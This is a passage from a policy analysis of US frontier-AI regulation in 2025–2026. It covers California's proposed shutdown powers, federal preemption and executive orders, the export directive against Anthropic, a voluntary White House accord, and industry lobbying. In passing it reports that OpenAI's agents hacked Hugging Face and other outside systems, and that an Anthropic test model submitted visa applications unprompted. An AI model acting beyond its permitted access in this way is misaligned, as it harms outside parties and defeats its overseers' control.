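The agency's report came out on 18 November. Four outside experts advised on it, including Alondra Nelson, who led the White House science office under President Biden, and Gillian Hadfield, a professor who studies how to regulate AI. Its central recommendation, as given in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), is that the "state, not companies themselves, should set baseline standards that all AI companies must follow". Companies would also have to submit to independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment.

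The new proposal departs from the "trust but verify" approach that Ziosi and colleagues see in SB 53. Alder's honest description of its quiz would no longer be enough if the state's standard required a laboratory trial.

Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), which carries a CalMatters article, reports that the state would license verification organisations and could revoke their licences. The state would also consider assigning auditors to companies itself, which would most directly address the conflict of interest that Saurous described. A surcharge on audit fees would help pay for CalCompute, the public computing cluster for researchers. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees, closing one of the gaps in SB 53.

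Developers of large AI systems would have to show that they could shut down their models. If a company refused to contain a dangerous system, state officials could order an immediate shutdown. The state could also limit the use of AI to design new AI, and developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate their research.

| | SB 1047 | November 2026 recommendations |
|---|---|---|
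| Who is covered | Developers of the largest and most expensive models | All AI companies, for the baseline standards |
| Standard for precautions | Reasonable care, as judged by a court | Mandatory standards set by the state |
| Outside checks | Annual audit | Testing and verification from training to deployment |
| Choice of auditor | The developer | Possibly the state |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down a model | The same, and the state can order it in an emergency |
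| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 48 hours |
| AI that designs AI | No specific limit | State can cap it |

The recommendations go further than the bill Newsom vetoed on nearly every point. State standards would partly address the complaint that SB 1047 was too vague. Covering all AI companies would also address Newsom's objection about smaller models, but it would burden start-ups unless the standards were much lighter for them. The governor's summary includes no equivalent of SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, although a mandatory standard could have the same effect.

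The shutdown power is the most striking proposal, but it would work only in some emergencies. Officials have to know about a dangerous model before they can order a company to stop it. In July, OpenAI took days to connect the attack on Hugging Face to its own models, though it was not refusing to act. Faster incident reports would help, but only once the company had noticed the problem. An order to a developer also could not recall an open model that others had already downloaded, a limit reflected in SB 1047's shutdown clause.

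### What still needs a statute

SB 813 and AB 1405 already allow state agencies to approve verification organisations and register auditors. Mandatory audits need a new law, because SB 813 rules them out as a condition of developing or deploying AI in California. The legislature would also have to create the safety standards, the shutdown power and the limits on automated AI research. It would have to amend SB 53 to shorten the deadline for incident reports, widen the definition of an incident or protect contractors who report dangers. Newsom's order could only instruct state agencies to study these changes.

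Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December 2026, but any that pass would go to Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January. Becerra has promised to act quickly, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). In a statement quoted by Lost Coast Outpost, he promises to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". It is less clear whether he will also support mandatory audits and state safety standards, which would affect developers every day, not only in an emergency.

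## Federal preemption and the return to voluntary commitments

The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a federal statute could displace SB 53, the RAISE Act, the Illinois act and any safeguards California's next governor signs into law. No such statute existed in early December 2026. President Trump had ordered his administration to challenge state AI laws, while his own safety measures for frontier models relied mostly on companies' consent.

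### How federal law displaces state law

Congress can preempt state law most directly with a clause that bars states from regulating a subject. Even without such a clause, a court can set aside a state law if companies cannot obey both that law and a federal statute, if the state law obstructs the federal statute's purpose, or if Congress has regulated the subject so fully that it left no room for the states. For example, if Congress required developers to keep the results of certain hacking tests secret, while California required public summaries of both hacking and biological tests, the federal rule would prevail for those hacking tests, but developers would still have to summarise their biological tests.

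A federal agency can also preempt state law by making a rule, but only if Congress has given it authority to do so. In 2019, a federal appeals court rejected the Federal Communications Commission's attempt to stop states from passing their own net neutrality rules, because the commission lacked that authority. An agency that tried to displace SB 53 would probably face the same objection, since no federal statute gives any agency general control over the safety of frontier models.

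The federal government or a developer could also ask a court to strike down a state law. Without a federal AI safety statute to rely on, the challenger would probably need a constitutional argument, such as that the law burdens interstate commerce too heavily. In 2023, the Supreme Court made that argument harder to win when it refused to strike down a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though farmers in other states raised most of the pigs.

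The First Amendment is a more serious threat to transparency duties. In 2024, the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against parts of two state laws. One required online services to report how their products might harm children, and the other required social media companies to report how they defined and policed content such as hate speech. The court held that both probably forced companies to express opinions on disputed subjects.

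A developer could make the same complaint about SB 53's requirement to publish summaries of its risk assessments. California could answer that the summaries concern the developer's own product and that each company chooses its own wording. The duty to follow a published framework would be easier to defend, because it regulates what a company does.

An executive order cannot displace a state law by itself, because a state attorney general has no duty to obey it.

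### The failed moratorium and the December 2025 order

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have banned states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. If the ban had become law, California could not have enforced SB 53, which Newsom signed that September, until 2035. The ban included no federal safety requirements to replace the state ones.

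The administration also tried to influence states through money. According to NOTUS, the AI Action Plan that it published in July 2025 included a plan to discourage state regulation. After Congress declined to add a ban to the annual defence bill, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. The order, published as the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), used all the routes open to the executive branch:

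- The Justice Department had 30 days to set up a task force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to list state laws it considered onerous, and states with such laws could lose some federal broadband money.
- The FCC was to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
- White House advisers were to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt them by statute.

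The FCC standard would affect frontier laws most directly, since those laws mainly require disclosure. But the commission's authority covers communications by wire and radio, and a safety framework for an AI model has little to do with either. The threat to withhold broadband funding may discourage legislatures from passing new laws, but it leaves existing laws in force.

The order did not stop states from legislating. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois passed its own act the following summer. As of early December 2026, no court ruling or federal rule appears to have displaced any part of the three frontier laws. Two of them do not take effect until January 2027, so a court might have considered a challenge to them premature.

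### What SB 53 provides if federal rules cover the same ground

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, as the Constitution already requires. It also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. If such a contract barred a company from revealing the results of classified tests, the company could presumably leave them out of its model report.

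Third, California's Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal law, rule or guidance document in place of the state's incident-reporting duty if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chooses to follow the federal standard must tell the office, and breaking that standard then violates SB 53. California could therefore enforce a federal reporting standard that had no penalties of its own.

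The option does not cover safety frameworks or model reports. Unless Congress preempted state law, a large frontier developer would still have to publish the framework California requires, even if a federal agency asked for one.

### Voluntary access under Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order lets federal officials examine powerful models before release if the developer agrees. It also tells agencies to create a classified test of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

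Agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. A company could ask the government whether its model was covered, then give officials access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* notes that industry representatives had argued that a longer period would slow releases.

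Biden's order required companies to report on their models but did not give officials access to them. Trump's order provides for access to the models themselves, which gives officials better evidence than a company's description of its tests, but developers can refuse. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

The classified threshold depends on what a model can do, so it reflects danger more closely than a count of computing operations does. But a developer has to ask the government whether the order covers its model, while it can calculate for itself whether the model will exceed 10^26 operations.

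The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers do not take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. Companies that join might get closer help with security but could also face more probing questions about their training data and test results. The benchmark also covers only hacking, so it would miss a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

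The administration finished the framework by 3 August, but an official gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 10 September, CBS News reported that the White House had still not published it. While the framework remains unpublished, outsiders cannot tell what companies agreed to do or score them against it, as researchers could with the 2023 White House commitments.

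### The export-control action against Anthropic

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government showed that it could restrict a model without any safety statute. On 12 June, it directed Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. A US official confirmed that the directive came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The Associated Press (2026) called the directive the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models.

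The directive covered both Fable, which Anthropic had released widely that week, and Mythos. The two used the same underlying model, but Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected users.

It also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees (Fortune, 2026). American export rules generally treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national in the country as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic concluded that the only way to comply was to switch off both models for everyone. The company also asked Amazon's cloud division to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to LBC.

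The government did not publish the directive, so outsiders cannot check which legal power Commerce used or what evidence it had. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Anthropic said the directive cited "national security authorities". Anthropic called the directive a misunderstanding and warned that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. By November, Anthropic had released a successor, Mythos 5.2.

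The immediate effect was as strong as anything SB 1047 would have allowed, and it took only a letter. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General would have had to go to court to stop a release, and the developer could have argued that its safeguards were adequate. But export controls are a poor substitute for a duty to maintain safeguards, because they depend on who uses a model. A developer that could reliably check its users' citizenship might have continued to serve Americans, including any who wanted to misuse the model. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Greenberg Traurig advises companies to consider whether they need controls to evaluate users' nationality.

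EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic's view that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The directive offered little transparency, and no statute set out how a company could show its model was safe enough.

### The September 2026 commitments

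The administration returned to voluntary promises after the Hugging Face breach and similar incidents at other companies. On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

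- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

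The accord set no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some in December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

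| | White House commitments, 2023 | Executive Order 14409 framework | September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Seven at first, later 16 | Any developer that chooses to take part | Six |
| Main subject | Testing before release, security and disclosure | Government access to models before release | Controls during training and deployment |
| Outside check | External red-teaming of models | Government tests of hacking ability | Audit of the company's controls |
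| Publication | A report on each significant new model | Framework still secret in September 2026 | Not among the four layers |
| Penalty | None | None | None |

The accord improves on the 2023 commitments by committing companies to stop their models from hacking other systems, which OpenAI's agents had done during a test, and by adding an auditor who examines the company as well as its models. Six companies could have auditors about a year before Illinois starts to require them. But the accord sends the audit results to the company's own board, whereas Illinois requires the auditor to report on compliance with a statute and the company to publish a redacted copy of the report.

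An independent committee might still have made a difference at OpenAI. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Directors who received such warnings directly could have demanded an explanation, though they could also have accepted the executives' answer.

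Trump called the accord "morally binding". Gold and Talcott (2026) report in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* that House Speaker Mike Johnson referred to "consequences" for companies that fall short, but the White House announced no way to enforce the accord. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse, he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that break public promises.

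State law could partly fill this gap. A company that falsely announced that it had hired an auditor could face a state deception claim, like the one California has brought against OpenAI. If a large frontier developer wrote the four layers into its SB 53 framework, California could also penalise it for failing to carry out the ones that concern catastrophic risk. Enforcement of the voluntary federal promises would then depend on the state laws that the administration wants to displace.

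The Cato Institute was more positive about the voluntary approach. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls the plan a positive step in many ways but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, oversees the accord. In October, after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, the task force told companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their models. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

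The task force warned companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification" or inadequate fixes. It formally adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI, with a deadline of 12 February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, one of the task force's leaders, is building a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and other problems. The system could cover far more than SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident.

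But the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting. Without a legal duty behind the system, the government would have to rely on pressure, such as the loss of federal contracts or another export-control letter. That may work well on a company that depends on the government's goodwill. But a company cannot tell in advance what will happen if it reports late, and the next president could abandon the system.

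### Proposals for a binding federal law

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a June 2026 draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In return, it would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

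If Congress passed this draft with immediate effect on 1 January 2027, New York might lose the power to enforce most of the RAISE Act on the day that law came into force. Illinois would probably have to start its audits two years later than planned. Developers would still face the draft's own audits, which would be stricter than anything in the three state laws because they cover whether developers' precautions are adequate.

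The word "development" could lead to lawsuits. SB 53 requires a public report when a company deploys a model, so California might argue that this requirement does not target development. General laws would be easier to defend. California's case against OpenAI rests on unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to every kind of business. Duball also reports a class action over the Hugging Face breach under a state law against unauthorised access to computers.

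In late July, after that breach, a bipartisan group of lawmakers introduced a narrower bill. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considered capable of causing catastrophic harm. This would give the federal government an explicit statutory power similar to the one it had used against Anthropic in June, and the power would apply whether or not foreigners used the system.

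Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the September accord but called it only "a start". He went much further in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed a law requiring a company to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The law would also let the government block training it considered too risky. Amodei does not want a general pause.

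| Proposal | Provision | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Disclose catastrophic risks | Transparency |
| Great American AI Act | Address those risks | Safeguard |
| Great American AI Act | Undergo checks by a licensed verifier | Independent audit |
| Homeland Security bill | Shut down a dangerous system when ordered | Safeguard |
| Amodei | Assess risks | Safeguard |
| Amodei | Accept outside tests and evaluators inside the company | Independent audit and outside testing |
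| Amodei | Not carry out training that the government blocks | Safeguard, close to prior approval |
| Amodei | Wait before using a much stronger model to build its successor | Safeguard |

None of these proposals had become law by early December. Johnson told reporters in September that advances in technology had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". Duball adds that Trump still opposed federal legislation. His adviser David Sacks dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning it would serve the companies it was meant to regulate.

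### One national standard or several state laws

The best argument for a national standard is that a catastrophe caused by a frontier model would affect more than one state. The federal government also has expertise that states lack. The National Security Agency can compare a model's hacking ability with classified knowledge of real attacks, while New York's new AI office hired its first full-time employee only in September. A single law could reduce legal uncertainty too. In documents for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", partly because it is unclear which laws apply to harm from chatbots.

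The California, New York and Illinois laws share most of their text, and frontier developers can often satisfy all three by following the strictest. This weakens the usual complaint about a patchwork of state rules for these companies. A company that discovers a critical safety incident at noon on 2 March 2027 would have until noon on 5 March to report it to New York and Illinois, and until 17 March to report it to California. Sending the same facts to all three states by the earlier deadline would cost little for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

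That solution might fail if states required different safeguards. California could require a laboratory trial before release, while New York required a different test and Illinois set its own limit on risk. A company would have to satisfy all three or withhold the model from some states. California's November recommendations therefore strengthen the case for a national standard, even though the laws already in force do not conflict much.

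Supporters of state laws can point out that no binding federal standard exists to replace them. Trump ended Biden's reporting requirements on his first day in office, and companies can leave the 2026 commitments without penalty. If Congress banned state laws without creating new federal duties, it would remove the only statutory duties in the country to publish a safety framework and follow it.

Congress has options between a ban and the present arrangement. It could set a national minimum and let states require more, though companies would still face different rules in different states. Or it could preempt only the state duties that federal law replaces. The Illinois act already offers a version of this, since it accepts an equivalent federal standard with equally rigorous audits. The September accord would not qualify, because it does not legally require an audit.

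## Why transparency duties passed where safeguard duties failed

Four frontier AI bills reached a governor between September 2024 and July 2026. Two, SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, required developers to put adequate safeguards in place. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after lawmakers agreed to replace it with a version without that requirement. The other two, SB 53 and the Illinois act, rely on frameworks that developers write themselves, and both became law.

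The California and New York legislatures were both willing to impose safeguard duties. SB 1047 and SB 53 cleared the California Senate by similar margins, and the Assembly also passed both, though it gave SB 53 a larger majority (57 to 7, according to the San Francisco Public Press). New York's legislature voted for a ban on dangerous releases even after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Any explanation therefore has to account for the choices of the two governors, and for why companies and investors fought SB 1047 much more loudly than SB 53.

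At least six explanations are in circulation, and each leads to different expectations:

| Explanation | What should have happened if it is right |
|---|---|
| Nobody knew enough to set a standard | Safeguard duties fail until the science matures, then return |
| Disclosure cost little because firms already did it | Firms accept duties that match their practice, and anything beyond it drops out |
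| Safeguard duties brought open-ended liability | Opposition fades once the liability goes, even if other burdens remain |
| A revenue threshold spared start-ups and open-model developers | Start-ups and open developers stop objecting, while the largest firms continue |
| Lobbying and the governors' politics decided the matter | Bills fail when the biggest spenders oppose them |
| An expert report and the lack of a federal law changed the setting | States act more readily after January 2025, and their laws follow the report |

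### How companies and investors moved

OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote to California officials about SB 1047 on 21 August 2024. OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that federal agencies should handle weapons risks as a matter of national security, and that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He saw a smaller role for the states, on issues such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

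Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that it leaned in favour of the amended bill but was not certain. It liked that the bill required developers to publish a safety framework and tied their liability to the framework's quality. It disliked the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions before any harm occurred.

Google wrote that SB 1047 would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, and more than 130 start-up founders signed a letter of protest with Y Combinator, according to Local News Matters. Meta objected to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. In all, 165 companies and organisations registered opposition.

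The fight over SB 53 was quieter. *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reports that opponents mostly made their case privately in Senator Wiener's office. They complained about needless paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. OpenAI (2025) asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with California's rules if they had joined certain European or federal arrangements. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it.

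| | SB 1047, 2024 | SB 53, 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Wanted European or federal arrangements to count as compliance; supported the law once signed | Supported the Illinois act; asked California for a stronger SB 53 |
| Anthropic | Cautiously favourable after amendments | Endorsed | Supported the Illinois act; called for mandatory outside tests |
| Google | Opposed | No public position | Signed the voluntary September accord |
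| Meta | Opposed | Funded a committee for candidates who want fewer AI rules | Signed the voluntary September accord |
| Andreessen Horowitz, an investor | Opposed | Helped found a national campaign group against strict state rules | The group spent millions against Alex Bores |

That group, Leading the Future, also opposed the original RAISE Act but accepted the rewritten version, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. His donations are separate from OpenAI's corporate positions, and by 2026 the two supported somewhat different policies.

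### What they spent on lobbying

California makes organisations disclose how much they spend on lobbying each quarter, but not how much goes to each bill, so the totals are easy to misread. Google spent more on lobbying the state in 2024 than in the previous 20 years combined, according to CalMatters (2025), and much of that came in the quarter when SB 1047 reached Newsom. But CalMatters (2024) reports that $9.75 million of the $10.7 million Google spent that quarter went to two associations, which ran advertisements against two bills that would have made technology companies pay for journalism. That left about $1 million for all its other lobbying, including any on SB 1047.

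The other known sums from 2024 are smaller still. In the first half of the year, Google and Meta together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying on SB 1047 and dozens of other policies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). OpenAI, which had never lobbied California officials before, spent nearly $140,000 over the whole year.

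Spending shifted towards elections in 2025. CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026) reports that AI and cryptocurrency companies spent more than $39 million, about as much as the oil and gas industry. Meta, which has annual revenue of $201 billion, accounted for nearly $30 million of that total, including $20 million for its new committee and a record $4.6 million on lobbying. Google spent more than $3.5 million on lobbying, Anthropic more than $200,000 and OpenAI more than $155,000.

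Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its most prominent target was Assemblymember Bores, one of the RAISE Act's two sponsors, who was running for Congress in Manhattan.

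The group spent about $8 million against him, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). Rival groups, including Public First Action, spent $19 million to support him. Public First Action was part of a network to which Anthropic had given $20 million. The network's head, Brad Carson, told Brown and colleagues that it had raised $30 million from non-profits before Anthropic contributed.

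Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 to Micah Lasher, a fellow state Assembly member. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), and promised to pursue much the same agenda, so the result was not a defeat for AI regulation. He also had $10 million in support from former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which campaigns for such laws, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits until the attacks made him famous. Calvin's account may be generous to his own side, but the side with the larger AI budget did lose.

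By late June, AI super PACs had spent more than $50 million on the 2026 elections, with nearly $28 million coming from groups that favour stricter rules and $22 million from groups that favour lighter ones. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the industry group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. A legislator who has watched $8 million go into one assemblymember's race may decide not to introduce a bill, and that decision would not appear in any voting record. But in Utah, state legislator Doug Fiefia, whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, won his race for the state Senate after attacking the super PACs.

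The spending on the Manhattan primary came too late to have caused the rewrite of the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature finished in March 2026. But Leading the Future was already raising money when California legislators weakened SB 53 in September 2025 and when Hochul negotiated her amendments that December.

### Did anyone know enough to set a standard?

The argument from ignorance is that a safeguard duty requires someone to decide how much precaution is enough, and in 2024 neither officials nor scientists could say. On this view, a bad rule might have wasted effort or made models less safe, so a sensible government would start with a duty to publish, which requires no such decision. Meta complained that SB 1047 created a mandate to meet "standards that don't exist". Hochul made a similar objection, that the RAISE Act was not specific enough.

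Officials can impose a duty without first having a standard. SB 1047's test of reasonable care did not depend on one, and courts judge engineers and doctors by such a test without a statute listing every precaution. Anthropic agreed that reducing AI risks was often closer to a research problem than to an established practice, but it still wanted flexible duties backed by "harder incentives", such as stronger liability or regulated insurance. It argued that companies subject only to transparency rules could announce very weak precautions and face nothing worse than public disapproval.

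Politicians also doubted the danger itself, and this explanation fits the record better. Mission Local reports that eight members of Congress from California told Newsom in 2024 that the concerns behind SB 1047 were "hypothetical". Loss of control was much harder to call hypothetical after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Four months after the attack, Newsom's advisers recommended mandatory safety standards.

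The science of testing had advanced far less in the meantime. Anthropic had guessed in 2024 that prescriptive rules might make sense in two to three years, once best practices were better established. The recommendations arrived on that schedule, but mainly in response to a series of incidents, and the state would still have to write the standards.

### Disclosure was cheap

Wiener presented SB 53 as putting into law what companies had already promised. By the summer of 2025, Transformer reports, most frontier developers except Meta had also signed the EU's AI Code of Practice, which obliges them to write safety frameworks and reports on their models. The code did not require them to publish the frameworks or reports in full. A developer that had signed already had most of the documents SB 53 would require, and the main thing the bill added was the risk of a penalty for breaking its commitments.

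The amendments to SB 53 support this explanation. Much of what legislators removed, including the annual audits, would have required more than most companies were doing. They also narrowed the duty to report the theft of model weights. Until 5 September 2025, the duty covered thefts that could create safety risks; after that, according to the San Francisco Public Press, it covered only those that led to death or injury.

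However, developers had also promised in 2023 to test their models and guard their weights, and SB 1047's versions of those duties met fierce resistance. The work was familiar, but having a court decide whether they had done it well enough was new. In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic supported a bill that required annual independent audits, even though such audits were not normal practice in the industry. An Illinois auditor checks a developer mainly against the act's disclosure duties and the developer's own framework, so the company can predict what it must do to get a good result. Developers seem to have cared about predictability at least as much as cost.

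### Fear of open-ended liability

In September 2024 the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its allies asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, citing "untenable liability risks regardless of culpability" among other complaints. Jacobin's *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024), an opinion piece supporting the bill, also argues that the industry especially did not want to be liable for harm its models caused. SB 53 left out SB 1047's liability provisions, and complaints then shifted from liability to paperwork, as one would expect if liability had been the main objection.

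Fears of liability under SB 1047 went beyond the bill's text. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two bills, describes SB 1047 as imposing strict liability, or liability without fault. But the bill's central test was reasonable care, which is a test of fault, though its release ban did not depend on fault. Under SB 53, victims of a careless developer can still sue for negligence. SB 1047 would have made such a claim easier to win and let the state bring its own.

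The industry's concerns about the bill varied. Anthropic considered the connection to liability one of the bill's main benefits but worried about enforcement before any harm occurred, while the Chamber put liability near the top of its objections.

Financial liability is a weaker explanation in New York, where the RAISE Act that passed in June 2025 capped penalties. A company could have calculated the most it would owe the state, but the safeguard duty was still dropped. Liability can be the whole explanation only if it also includes the risk that a court would block a release on grounds the developer could not foresee.

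### Start-ups and open models

Start-ups were the most sympathetic opponents of SB 1047, even though the bill would have covered few of them directly. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to companies above a revenue threshold, which excludes start-ups. The San Francisco Public Press counts only five companies above it: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, praised this distinction in KQED's *Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, saying his company did not want to "even just be accused of stifling competition".

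The revenue threshold probably explains why investors said less publicly about SB 53, since it was hard to present a law covering five very large companies as a threat to small ones. It explains less about the votes, because SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act both passed their legislatures without one.

The $500 million revenue threshold also did little for Meta, which had released the best-known American open models and earns far more than that. SB 53 addressed open developers' worries about SB 1047 by dropping the duties that had caused them. If SB 1047 had kept its safeguard duties and added a revenue threshold, Meta would have had the same objections.

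### Money, access and two governors

Spending alone did not decide these outcomes, since SB 53 passed in a year when Meta's lobbying in California reached a record. The case for industry influence rests more on access to Newsom. Google's founders attended his wedding in 2008, and more than half a dozen technology executives and investors, including Ron Conway, each gave over $100,000 to his campaign against a recall, according to the Los Angeles Times. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an opinion piece, adds that Andreessen Horowitz hired a confidant of the governor as a lobbyist.

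Days before the veto, Newsom made the decision sound quite open to persuasion, saying that a bill like SB 1047 "depends on who the last person on the call was". He had listened backstage at a conference while two leaders in the field argued opposite sides. Opposition came from the industry, but Elon Musk and many Hollywood actors supported the bill. Nancy Pelosi, a senior Democrat from San Francisco, opposed it, which gave Newsom, also a Democrat, political cover for a veto.

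None of this proves that donors changed Newsom's mind. In the same month, he signed a law restricting addictive social media feeds for children, despite objections from the Chamber of Progress, whose members include Meta and Google. In 2026, when he had the same friends and donors, he commissioned recommendations that turned out stricter than SB 1047.

Influence is more plausible in the editing of SB 53. Wiener's spokesperson said the late amendments came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener could not recall many details, and his staff would not identify who had asked for which change. The San Francisco Public Press found that a legislative committee also withheld its communications with Wiener, under an exemption that allows withholding but does not require it. Newsom's office had therefore helped negotiate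 the bill he signed, much as Hochul did in New York. Legislators had good reason to ask what Newsom would accept, because he had just vetoed one bill.

The governors' preferences explain the outcomes in both states, but that still leaves the question of why both governors preferred disclosure.

### The expert report and the missing federal law

OpenAI's letter against SB 1047 relied heavily on federal action, citing Biden's executive order, the White House commitments and several bills in Congress as reasons for California to hold back. Five months later, President Trump revoked the order. In September 2025, Anthropic wrote that it would still prefer federal rules, but that advances in AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". The Daily Herald's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill* reports that when Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois act, he said Congress and the president should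 be passing such a law but had been unwilling.

The gap in federal law after the revocation of Executive Order 14110 helps explain why states acted, but not why they chose disclosure. The gap was just as good a reason to require safeguards, which New York's legislature tried to do after the revocation.

The report by Newsom's expert group explains more about the law's form. Fisher Phillips noted that SB 53 had better prospects than SB 1047 partly because it matched the blueprint Newsom had asked for. But legislators dropped the audits that the report had inspired, so they did not simply follow the experts. The report made it easier for Newsom to sign a frontier AI law without appearing to reverse himself, but it left plenty of room to bargain over the law's contents.

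### Too many changes at once

Between the veto and SB 53, California changed the kind of duty, the liability, the companies covered and the size of the penalties. Over the same year, control of the federal government changed, the experts reported and Anthropic moved from cautious approval to an endorsement. It is impossible to tell from one veto and one signature which of these mattered most. The effects of Hochul's amendments are also hard to separate, since they removed the release ban, introduced the revenue threshold and cut the penalties together.

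The two useful comparisons are narrower:

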